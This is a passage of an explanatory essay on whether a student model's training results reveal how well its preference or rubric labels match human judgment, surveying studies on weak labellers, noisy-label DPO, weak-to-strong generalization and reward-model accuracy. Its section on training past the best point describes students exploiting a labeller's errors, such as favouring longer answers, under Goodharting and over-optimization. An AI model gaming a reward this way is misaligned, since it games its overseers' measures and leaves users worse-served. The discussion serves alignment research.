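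The later results fit premise 2 somewhat better than the first round's did. Over the ten rounds, the two kinds of labels matched least on standing, which ended with the largest gap. But they matched most on walking, which had a larger gap than running. These results can't show much more, because there were only three tasks and they differed in difficulty.

Agreement among people is also a poor guide to training results here. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, while the students trained on people's labels fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues infer that people struggle to guide a student once its behaviour is close to the target. This is plausible, but the built-in reward also scored the students, so a figure that stood in a way that people liked but the reward didn't would get a low score. People may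 also have applied the task descriptions loosely, since the figure that learned to walk from human labels was running, with both feet off the ground at once.

The researchers then tested directly whether labels with more human agreement make better training data. They trained students on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement among the 50 voters, the 100 with the least, or 100 random ones.

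| Pairs used for training | Score on standing | Score on walking | Score on running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the least agreement produced the worst student every time. But on two of the three tasks, random pairs produced a better student than the pairs with the most agreement. Perhaps the pairs that everyone agrees on are too easy to teach the student much.

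### A small labeller that often disagreed with people

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used OPT-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, as the labeller. They split about 100,000 human-labelled pairs of chatbot responses into two parts, trained the labeller on the human labels in one part, and had it label the other. They then trained one student model on the labeller's choices and another on the original human labels for the same pairs, so the source of the labels was the only planned difference.

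The labeller agreed with people on 60.6% of pairs, a kappa of only about 0.21 if the labels are balanced. But a 1.3-billion-parameter student model trained on its labels scored 4.84, compared with 4.63 for the student trained on human labels. Before any of this training, the model scored about 2.2. A separate reward model, not people, gave the scores.

Tao and Li say that the small labeller can match or exceed human feedback, but their results support "match" better than "exceed". When they repeated the experiment with five other random splits, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, and the scores varied between runs by more than that difference. GPT-4 also compared the two kinds of student on 100 prompts for each of five student models, and the win rates were all close to 50%. A test with 100 prompts could easily miss a difference of five percentage points, but it would have detected a large one.

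The labeller was trained on tens of thousands of human labels, so its results don't show that a small model can judge well without human help. It may need only modest help, though, since its student did almost as well as the one trained on human labels even when the labeller was given only a sixteenth of the data. GPT-4, which had a prompt but no such training, was a slightly worse labeller as measured by the students' scores, though it is a far more capable model.

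Tao and Li also trained student models on selected subsets of the labels. For comparison, they made a corrupted set by reversing 39.4% of the human labels at random, so that it matched the original human labels as often as the small labeller's labels did.

| Labels used for training | Match with human labels | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 100% | 4.63 |
| Small labeller, all pairs | 60.6% | 4.84 |
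| Small labeller, only pairs where it matched people | 100% | 4.78 |
| Small labeller, only pairs where it contradicted people | 0% | 4.01 |
| Human labels, 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Only the randomly reversed labels | 0% | 1.53 |

This is the clearest evidence in the five studies against inferring the labels' agreement with human judgment from a student's score. Two sets of labels with the same 60.6% agreement produced students that scored 4.84 and 3.91. Two other sets contradicted people on every pair, yet one produced a student much better than the untrained model and the other produced a student worse than it.

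The table also gives some support to premise 2. When Tao and Li removed the randomly reversed labels, the student's score rose from 3.91 to 4.57, even though it trained on fewer pairs. When they removed the small labeller's mismatches, which were mostly on pairs of similar quality, the score hardly changed. Increasing agreement therefore helped much more when the errors were random than when they were the labeller's own.

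Some of the labels counted as errors may be reasonable. In one pair, the question was which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The human annotator preferred a reply that asked what the person meant by benefits, while the small labeller preferred one that suggested kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The reward model that scored the students gave the small labeller's choice the higher score, as it did on 44.3% of the mismatches, and many readers would also prefer that reply. The labels still differ from the human ones, though, and the reward model's agreement with some of them may mean that it would have scored the labeller's student generously in any case.

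### Twelve labellers for medical, financial and legal answers

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Handshake AI compared many more labellers, and much newer ones. They tested whether developers could save money on verifiers, their term for labellers that grade answers against a rubric. They screened 52 models on medical questions and chose 12 of widely varying quality to use as verifiers in training. The students were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, answering questions in medicine, finance and law.

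The labellers' verdicts on the rubric criteria supplied the reward. Plesner and colleagues measured how well these verdicts agreed with those of three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5), not with those of people. The link to human judgment is a small check in which two experts reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, and the experts might have found some errors if they had graded the answers themselves before seeing Claude's verdicts.

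The main measure of agreement was F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the criteria the labeller marked as met that the reference model also marked as met. Recall is the share of the criteria the reference model marked as met that the labeller also marked as met. F1 is 1 when the two mark exactly the same criteria as met.

The table gives results for eight of the twelve labellers on the medical questions, with the largest student. The mixed set combines hard questions with easier ones.

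| Labeller | F1, hard set | Student's score, hard set | F1, mixed set | Student's score, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
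| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | – | 0.33 |

Models with higher label agreement sometimes produced worse students. On the mixed set, GPT-OSS 20B had an F1 of 0.81 and its student scored 0.37, while Grok 4.20 had an F1 of 0.71 and its student scored 0.46. On the hard set, the two Gemma models had F1 values of 0.83 and 0.76, but their students both scored 0.34.

The strangest case is Qwen3 8B, which had the same F1 on the hard set as Gemma 4 26B, one of the best labellers. The student trained with Qwen3 8B scored only 0.08, half its score without training, and the smaller students trained with it also ended up below their starting scores. Plesner and colleagues don't know why. A check of agreement would have passed both labellers.

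Low agreement did harm at the bottom of the range, where LFM2 24B's verdicts matched those of the reference models only about half the time, which is close to guessing. The largest student trained with this model still improved a little, but the smallest student's score on the mixed set fell from 0.29 to 0.03, and its answers shrank from about 800 tokens to one.

The pattern in finance was similar. Six of the eight students scored 0.45 or 0.46, though their labellers' F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. LFM2 24B had an F1 of 0.41, and its student had the lowest score, 0.34, which was well above the untrained model's 0.23. GPT-OSS 120B was the exception, because its F1 was 0.76 but its student scored only 0.38. By the end of training, 96% of that student's answers were cut off at the length limit, up from 9% at the start. This could explain the low score without any fault in the labeller's verdicts,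 though answers grew longer with every labeller in finance and law. In law, all seven students scored between 0.37 and 0.43, compared with 0.30 for the untrained model.

Plesner and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores could be explained by agreement. Without Qwen3 8B as a labeller, the choice of labeller explained 25.5% of the variation, beyond what the task, the student's size and the choice of reference model explained. Accuracy, the share of matching verdicts, explained 16.5%, or about two-thirds as much. For the largest student alone, with Qwen3 8B included, the choice of labeller explained 43.4%, while F1 explained only 3.0% and no other measure of agreement did much better. Agreement therefore accounts for either most of the differences between labellers or almost none of them, depending largely on whether one unusual labeller, Qwen3 8B, is included.

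Imprecise measurement may partly explain the failure to rank the better labellers. Agreement on the mixed set was measured on only 40 questions, with about 450 criteria in all, so a difference of a few points could be chance. The researchers also didn't repeat their training runs under controlled conditions, and two runs with the same labeller might well differ by several hundredths. Such noise would obscure a real relationship among labellers of similar quality, but the very weak ones would still be easy to identify. It is very unlikely to explain the collapse with Qwen3 8B, which affected students of all three sizes.

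### Where agreement did predict the scores

*Mathematics and science* provide the best support for premise 2. *PRIME* (2026) is a benchmark of 2,530 worked solutions that are hard to check. Experts marked a solution as valid only if both the reasoning and the final answer were right. The researchers then trained two student models with each of five labellers, using the labeller's verdicts on the reasoning as part of the reward. The labellers' agreement with the experts ranged from 73% to 82%. Over that range, the smaller student's average score on seven tests rose from 34.2 to 41.7, and the larger student's rose from 40.7 to 47.1.

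Agreement with the experts explained 94% of the variation in the smaller student's scores and 92% in the larger one's. Even among fairly good labellers, each extra point of agreement was associated with about one more point in the smaller student's score.

However, the calculation covers only five labellers. The researchers left out a sixth that they had also used for training, a rule-based program that checks only the final answer. It agreed with the experts least, at 66%, but the smaller student scored 35.0 when trained with it, higher than when trained with two of the five language models. Including the program lowers the share of variation explained to about 59% for the smaller student and 85% for the larger.

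The fit may also depend on the subject. A solution in mathematics is either valid or not, so a labeller that agrees with experts is mostly correct, and the tests reward the student for being correct too. In medical advice and summaries, labels can more easily differ from people's and still be good to train on, so the close fit in *PRIME* may not carry over to them.

### What a good score can rule out

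Plesner and colleagues' results can be used to calculate a rough likelihood ratio from real students instead of invented numbers. Here, a student counts as good if it scored at least 0.40 on the mixed medical questions, and the twelve labellers are grouped by how often their verdicts matched the reference models'.

| Labeller's accuracy | Labellers | Good students |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 4 | 3 |
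| 70% to 79% | 5 | 4 |
| Below 70% | 3 | 0 |

Labellers in the top and middle groups were about equally likely to produce a good student, with a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.80, or roughly 0.9. A good score would therefore not help a developer tell which of these two groups a labeller belonged to. But none of the three weakest labellers produced a good student. Adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to each group, a standard way to handle such small counts, gives a ratio of about 3.3 to 1 in favour of the top group over the bottom one.

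These figures are crude, and they depend on the cut-off. On the hard questions, with a cut-off of 0.30, the three groups have three good students out of four, two out of five and none out of three. The ratio between the top two groups is then about 1.9, which is weak evidence. Both versions suggest the same weaker form of premise 2, that very poor labels tend to produce worse students, but among reasonably good labellers, more agreement doesn't reliably produce a better student.

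The agreement rate that counts as very poor seems to depend on the task. In Plesner and colleagues' study, labellers that matched the reference models on about two-thirds of rubric criteria were among the worst. On preference pairs, Lee and colleagues' small labeller matched people 62.7% of the time and Tao and Li's matched them 60.6%, yet both produced students that compared well with those trained on better labels. A developer therefore can't apply a threshold from one kind of task to another.

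The baseline for the student's score also matters. Tao and Li's student improved from about 2.2 to 4.01 after training on labels that contradicted people on every pair. A student can therefore beat the untrained model even when its labels never match human judgment, at least on pairs that were, in effect, selected because the labeller disagreed with people.

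## Why training can work on labels that disagree with people

A student model adjusts one set of parameters to fit thousands of labels together, so a single wrong label usually has little effect unless others push the parameters in the same direction. The harm from a labeller's errors therefore depends on how they are distributed across the pairs and on what the student has already learned about the task, but an agreement rate doesn't measure either of these.

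### Random errors average out

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability P, and some process reverses each label with probability e, regardless of the content. A label in favour of A can then arise in two ways. Either people preferred A and the label survived, or people preferred B and the process reversed the label. Adding the two probabilities gives:

learned preference for A = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = (1 − 2e)P + e

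Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that a student trained with DPO on unlimited data of this kind would learn exactly this probability. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the order of the two responses:

learned preference − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(P − 1/2)

For any e below one half, the two sides have the same sign, so the student still ranks A and B as people do. In principle, labels that match people's labels only 51% of the time could teach a student the right order for every pair.

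Training on these labels does shrink the margin, however. If e = 0.4 and people favour A in a pair 90% of the time, the learned preference is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.58, so the margin over 50% falls from 40 points to 8. Chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a margin a fifth as large takes about 5² = 25 times as many labels.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a whole model. They prove that the student's error is at most proportional to:

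1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

Here d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labels. Setting e to 0.4 multiplies the bound by five, and offsetting that increase takes 25 times as many labels. The proof covers a simplified student and a version of DPO that corrects for a known rate of reversed labels.

The factor of 25 is a minimum that applies to pairs on which people are almost evenly split. When people favour A 90% of the time, the original labels vary little, while labels that split 58 to 42 vary a lot, so matching the original precision takes about 68 times as many labels.

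Training data is always limited, so random errors do some harm in practice. Liang and colleagues reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained two student models on each version with DPO. They then used GPT-4 to compare the students' chat answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and their summaries with reference summaries.

| Dataset | Student | Win rate, original labels | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
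|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mistral-7B | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Llama-2-7B | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Alpaca (chat) | Mistral-7B | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Alpaca (chat) | Llama-2-7B | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Reddit summaries | Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Reddit summaries | Llama-2-7B | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

Reversing 40% of the labels leaves 60% agreement with the originals, a kappa of about 0.2. On UltraFeedback, Mistral still won 82.7% of comparisons. A developer who saw only that figure would have little reason to suspect the labels. Results on summarization fell much more. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarization is more objective than chat and therefore more sensitive to noise. If so, a good score is better evidence about the labels in summarization than in chat.

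Developers can also train in ways that tolerate random errors. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the usual loss on each pair with this one:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as given) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

On average, this equals the loss on the labels before the reversals. The developer has to know or estimate the rate e. Liang and colleagues' own method doesn't need it. Their method gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the student's current predictions, and it discards the fifth of the pairs with the largest loss. With this method, Llama-2-7B won 78.8% of comparisons on summaries after training on the original labels and 79.2% after training on labels with 40% reversed, so its score didn't show how many labels were wrong.

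### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula for random errors uses the same e for every pair, but a labeller's errors usually cluster. Suppose a labeller always prefers the longer response, and people prefer the shorter one on 40% of pairs. Agreement is 60%, the same as with random reversals at e = 0.4. But on the pairs where people prefer the shorter response, e is 1, and the formula gives 1 − P. The student learns the opposite of what people want on those pairs, and more labels reinforce the error. For the student to learn what people prefer, e must stay below one half for each kind of pair it can distinguish, and the average error rate doesn't show whether it does.

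Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of error in the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The students were simple classifiers that answered science questions using a language model's internal activity. One set of labels came from a classifier that saw only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly. The other set had the same number of errors, placed at random. Students trained on the first set were hardly more accurate than their labels, while students trained on the second were substantially more accurate.

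Tao and Li's results seem to contradict this, because their small labeller's own errors did less harm than the same number of random ones. This is probably because the small labeller mostly contradicted people on pairs of similar quality, where P is close to one half and the wrong order does little harm. Random reversals also hit pairs in which one response was clearly better, and tens of thousands of pairs may have been too few to average them out. So random errors aren't always safer than consistent ones, but they become safer as the data grows, whereas the harm from a labeller's consistent mistakes depends on their subject and stays about the same.

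### Students that correct their labellers

A student model can also do better than its labels because it has already learned something about the task. A language model pretrained on millions of product reviews can probably tell praise from complaint before it is trained on any labels. The labels then only have to indicate which distinction the developer wants, and even fairly poor labels may do that. Burns and colleagues call this result weak-to-strong generalization.

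Their procedure has three steps. They first train a small model on correct labels, which makes it a mediocre labeller. They have it label new examples, and train a much larger student on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three accuracies:

PGR = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

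The ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the labeller is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matched its labeller would have a PGR of zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and varied greatly in size. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions that need common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its labeller was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest labellers, but could recover more than 40% when labeller and student were closer in size.

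Results were much worse for reward modelling, where the student had to predict which responses people had preferred in the comparisons used to train ChatGPT. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. If the labeller had 60% accuracy and the ceiling was 80%, recovering 10% of the gap would put the student at 62%.

The reward modelling result is the most relevant to preference labels because the correct answers were human preferences. It suggests that a model trained on a weak labeller's preferences keeps most of the labeller's disagreements with people. Burns and colleagues raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points by first training the student on the text of the responses, without the preferences. When they also stopped training at the best point, the PGR reached 30% to 40%, but they needed correct labels to find that point.

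Burns and colleagues also tested what happens when errors are very easy to copy. In the language tasks, they added a sentence to each prompt giving the labeller's answer and asking for the student's opinion. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Without the added sentence, larger students reproduced fewer of the labeller's errors than smaller ones did, but they warn that future models may be much better at imitating whoever supervises them. The students had also probably read human answers to similar questions during pretraining, which would have made it easier to correct the labeller's errors.

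When a student model corrects errors in its training labels, its performance makes the labels look better than they are. If the labels are right 60% of the time and the student trained on them is right 70% of the time, anyone who judges the labels by the student's accuracy will overestimate their accuracy by ten percentage points. Such correction should be less common when the labeller is the stronger model, as in Lee and colleagues' main experiment, because the student then has less knowledge to correct the labels with.

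### What correction requires

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student model can learn from a set of labels without reproducing all of them. Their labeller is a crude rule that marks a film review as positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse is true. A favourable review of a horror film might praise its "horrible" monster and so get the wrong label. The rule would correctly label a paraphrase that used "incredible" instead of "horrible". If the student treats paraphrases alike, it can't match both the wrong label on the original and the right label on the paraphrase.

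Correction therefore needs wrongly labelled examples to have correctly labelled neighbours, a property that Lang and colleagues call expansion. It also needs a student that usually gives neighbours the same answer. For a student that always does so and fits the labels reasonably well, their bound is:

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the share of wrong labels, which must be below one half, and c measures how thoroughly the correctly labelled examples neighbour the wrongly labelled ones. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 30% of them overall, and c is 0.8. The student's error is then at most 0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.24, which is lower than the labels' 0.30. If c were zero, the bound would be 0.60, which is too high to be useful.

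In their experiment on real reviews, the rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered and 33% of the positive ones. The student's worst error over five runs was 4% on the negative reviews, so it had corrected most of the mistakes. On the positive reviews, its worst error was 35%, slightly higher than the labels' error. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, as expected from the theory.

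The choice of student also affects whether training reproduces the labels' errors. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", fitting the labels perfectly and repeating every error. Their student used a pretrained model's representation of the whole review, which made the labeling rule harder to copy.

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove a more extreme result. In their setting, as the amount of data grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% even though it is trained on labels whose accuracy approaches 50%, no better than a coin toss.

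The labeller in the proof learns from a small number of correct labels and ends up with a rule that points only very slightly towards the truth. It then labels a much larger set of examples. Each label carries a faint trace of the right answer, and the student adds up these traces. Most of the labeller's errors depend on features that carry little weight in the student's representation, so they accumulate more slowly. The student's final accuracy is:

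accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

The number λ is the ratio of the surviving signal to the contamination from everything else. The student is right 53% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 97% of the time at λ = 10. It could have represented the labeller's rule exactly, so it doesn't succeed merely because it can't copy the errors.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Both models are linear, their features follow a normal distribution, and the labeller's features are a subset of the student's. A single feature determines the correct answer, and it has to stand out more in the student's representation than in the labeller's. The number of machine labels matters too. With too few, the student only guesses, like the labeller, and Wu and Sahai expect it to start imitating the labeller once labels far outnumber features. In their simulations, which began with 50 correct labels, accuracy rose gradually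 and didn't jump to 100%. The theorem shows that a good student needn't have had good labels, but not how often language models succeed on labels this bad.

Other theoretical work from 2025 is mostly about when students correct their labellers' mistakes. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes labellers and students trained with regularization, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting noise. If the labeller's penalty was too weak, a student with a suitable penalty can correct the labeller's mistakes. If the labeller's penalty was already ideal or too strong, a student of the same kind can't outperform it. A student whose penalty suits the task better, perhaps because of better pretraining, can outperform even a perfectly tuned labeller.

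The third mechanism probably comes closest to what happens in a chatbot. The task has an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that it shares with many other tasks. The labeller knows only the easy part. The student learns that part from the labels and already knows the hard part from pretraining. Similarly, a student may learn from a mediocre labeller's preference labels to answer politely and to the point, while getting its facts from pretraining.

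In these results, correction depends on both the labeller and the student. That fits a 2026 finding by Plesner and colleagues that the weakest labeller slightly improved the largest student and ruined the smallest. If the same labels can help one student and harm another, we can't judge how good they are from either student's score alone.

### Why accuracy on test pairs predicts so little

When a reward model stands between the labels and the student, developers usually check it by its accuracy on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs. To test this practice, Wen and colleagues made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels. Each in turn stood in for human judgment while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. The researchers then measured how much of the possible improvement a student achieved when it trained on a substitute:

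share achieved = (improvement with the substitute) / (improvement with the stand-in for human judgment)

The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several responses and involves no training. It was 0.64 for reinforcement learning, so accuracy explained about 41% of the variation. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, though "moderate" might be fairer. But their reward models differed only in how many labels were randomly reversed. Real labellers also make different systematic errors, which could easily weaken the relationship.

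The choice of test pairs also mattered. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with performance on mathematics under best-of-n selection, but only 0.15 under reinforcement learning. Ranking five responses to each prompt instead of two improved the predictions a little. Drawing the test responses from the model about to be trained didn't consistently help.

Training can work on labels that disagree with people partly because reinforcement learning depends on reward variance as well as accuracy. Razin and colleagues show that low variance slows learning. They also prove that, for any starting student, some perfectly accurate reward model will train it arbitrarily slowly and some almost completely inaccurate one will train it fast.

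The inaccurate reward model in the proof gives one good response a far higher reward than all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it would rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly. The student would still improve quickly by learning to give the good response, provided it already gave that response reasonably often. The proof assumes a simplified student with a separate parameter for every response. It also doesn't apply to best-of-n selection, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. That may be why accuracy was the better predictor for best-of-n in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

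Razin and colleagues measured which properties of a reward model correlated with the student's true improvement after one pass through the training prompts. Here too, they used another reward model in place of human judges.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with true improvement |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the student's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses in an existing dataset | −0.51 |
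| Accuracy and variance combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, because they came from only a handful of reward models, one of which was the perfectly accurate copy that the researchers had deliberately given a low variance. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the students' true performance didn't improve to match. A developer needs a reward model with both accuracy and high variance, and agreement between labels and people helps only with accuracy.

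In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at different stages of the reward models' training. The reward models' accuracy ranged from about 64% to 77% for factuality, and from below 50% to about 70% for relevance and completeness. Those with moderate accuracy produced the best language models, and the researchers conclude that very accurate reward models cause overfitting.

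This is weak evidence that accuracy does harm. Three other reward models scored the students. They were 70%, 78% and 71% accurate, about as accurate as the best reward models in the experiment, so they could easily have misranked students that were close in quality. Reward variance doesn't fully explain the result. For relevance, the most successful reward model gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one, but for factuality, the most successful one gave less varied rewards. The safer conclusion is that, within a range of about 10 to 25 points, accuracy didn't determine which student came out best.

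### Training past the best point

A labeller that agrees with people at the start of training may disagree with them later, because the student's responses change. Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 60 words and shorter ones beyond that, while the labeller always prefers the longer one. If the untrained student writes 20 to 50 words, the labeller agrees with people about length on every pair. Training makes the summaries longer, and people like them more until they reach 60 words. After that, people like them less as they get longer, but the labeller's scores keep rising.

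Researchers call this over-optimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimizes it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using one reward model in place of people, the method that Wen and Razin later adopted.

Wen and colleagues analyse the mildest form, the regressional Goodhart effect, in which each reward is the response's true value plus independent noise. The highest-scoring responses are then partly good and partly lucky. If s is the standard deviation of the true values and t that of the noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then:

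share of the gain that is real = s² / (s² + t²)

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(s/t)/π

(Wen and colleagues write the accuracy as an integral, which simplifies to this.) When s and t are equal, the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and half of any gain in reward is real. The real share is about 10% at 60% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy.

With noise of this kind, every increase in reward brings some true improvement, however small, so the student never gets worse. For performance to fall, the reward model must have errors that the student can exploit, such as overrating long responses. When Wen and colleagues selected from more and more responses, true quality hardly fell with one stand-in for human judgment, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every substitute, even though the accuracies were similar. How performance changes over a longer run can therefore reveal something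 about the labeller's errors that neither its accuracy nor an early score would show.

A similar rise and fall occurs without reinforcement learning. In Burns and colleagues' reward modelling experiments, when the student was much larger than its labeller, its accuracy on human preferences often rose at first and then dropped well before it had seen all the data once. It had not yet seen any example twice, so it was presumably learning the pattern of the labeller's errors rather than memorizing individual examples. Stopping training at the best point typically raised the PGR by about 5 points in these experiments, and by 15 on the language tasks.

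Random errors become harmful again when a model trains on the same data repeatedly. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with 20% of the summary labels reversed, Mistral-7B beat the reference summaries 56.8% of the time after one pass through the data, but only 48.6% after three. With the original labels, Llama-2-7B was still improving on its second pass.

The length of training therefore affects what can be inferred about the labels from a student's score. In a short run, the spread of the rewards can matter more than their accuracy, and the student may not yet have learned to exploit the labeller's weaknesses. In an invented example, one labeller agrees with people 80% of the time, while another agrees 65% of the time and favours long answers. After a short run, students trained with either labeller win 65% of comparisons. After a long run, the first student wins 72% and the second 50%.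 The early score has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence about which labeller the developer used, while the late score would be strong evidence.

Developers have good reason to stop training early, since they want the best student. Many also save several versions and keep the one that scores highest, as Lee and colleagues did with four versions of each student. This makes sense for releasing a model, but it discards the later versions, where a bad labeller's errors would be easiest to see.

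## Ceilings and ties

Students trained on two sets of labels may score about the same because the labels are equally good, or because the experiment couldn't have revealed a difference. Three kinds of ceiling can hide a difference. People disagree with one another, so even a perfect labeller won't match all of their labels. The students' test may be nearly saturated, with most students already scoring close to the maximum. Or the student may be too small to benefit from better labels.

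### How high the human ceiling is

Researchers can estimate the human ceiling from how often people agree with one another. Suppose every pair has one right answer and each annotator gives it with probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between annotators = q² + (1 − q)²

If they agree 75% of the time, then:

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.75 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.854

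A labeller that was always right would match an annotator whenever the annotator was right, so it would show 85.4% agreement. For a labeller that is right with probability x:

measured agreement = xq + (1 − x)(1 − q)

Setting this to 78% gives x ≈ 0.90, so a labeller with 78% agreement would be right about 90% of the time, and one with 62.7% agreement about 68% of the time. Noise in the human labels multiplies every difference in accuracy between labellers by 2q − 1, which is 0.71 here, so a 22-point gap in accuracy becomes a 15-point gap in agreement.

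The calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer, that all pairs are equally hard, that annotators are equally accurate, and that the errors of the annotators and the labeller are all independent. It also assumes that both agreement figures describe the same pairs. All of these assumptions can easily fail in real data.

The ceiling depends on how difficulty varies across pairs. Suppose half the pairs are so clear that everyone agrees and the other half are toss-ups. Two annotators still agree 75% of the time, but no labeller can expect to match a new annotator on more than 75% of pairs. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs put the ceiling between 75% and 85.4%, as long as annotators choose independently on each pair. So a labeller with 78% agreement might have room to improve, or it might already be at the ceiling. If the toss-ups come from lasting differences in taste, those pairs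 have no right answer for the labeller to find.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. If annotators tend to pick the longer summary even when it is worse, they will agree with one another more often than their accuracy would suggest. A labeller with the same habit could then exceed the calculated ceiling, because it would predict human labels very well, including the mistaken ones.

Lee and colleagues compared their best labeller's 78% agreement with an estimate that people agree on 73% to 77% of the dataset, and concluded that the labeller performs well in absolute terms. But the 78% covers only pairs on which the annotator was highly confident, and people would presumably agree more often on those than on the whole dataset. If they agreed on 90% of them, the calculation above would make the labeller right about 81% of the time, instead of the 90% implied by the whole-dataset rate.

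### Saturated tests and small students

Noisy human judgments also limit win rates. In Lee and colleagues' study, raters preferred the student's summaries to human-written reference summaries in 79% of comparisons when the student was trained on AI labels, and in 80% when it was trained on human labels. If the raters were right 85.4% of the time, a student that always wrote the better summary would win only 85.4% of comparisons. Both students would then be within about six points of the maximum, which leaves little room for better labels to make a visible difference.

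A ban on ties can hide differences too. Lee and colleagues asked raters to rank the answers without ties, so raters had to pick one even when two summaries seemed equally good. Suppose two students' answers are equally good on 60% of prompts, and one student is better on 70% of the rest. That student's expected win rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58%. The two students in the study often wrote similar summaries, so prompts that draw out different answers would make a better test.

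The effect of the student's size is harder to assess. Lee and colleagues built both the student and the reward model on the smallest PaLM 2 model, which may be one reason the reward model reached only 79.3% accuracy on summaries even with human labels. Some of its errors must come from noise in the labels, but a larger reward model might have avoided others. The researchers also trained on human and AI feedback together and saw no improvement over human feedback alone. This could be because the student had already learned all it could, or because the AI labels had nothing to add.

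A developer can check for this ceiling by training a larger student on the same two sets of labels. If the gap between the scores grows, the smaller student's scores understated the difference between the labels. Small students don't always have this effect. In Plesner and colleagues' study, the weakest labeller's faults were easiest to see with the smallest student.

### How many comparisons a tie takes

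Studies of AI feedback often report "no significant difference" between two students. This means only that chance could easily have produced the observed gap, not that the students are equal. A small study will usually fail to detect a real difference.

The number of comparisons needed for each student is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the true win rates against the same baseline. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). A study needs about 3,700 comparisons for each student to distinguish win rates of 71% and 68%, as for Lee and colleagues' two labellers. It needs about 7,900 to distinguish 73% from 71%, and about 36,000 to distinguish 64% from 63%.

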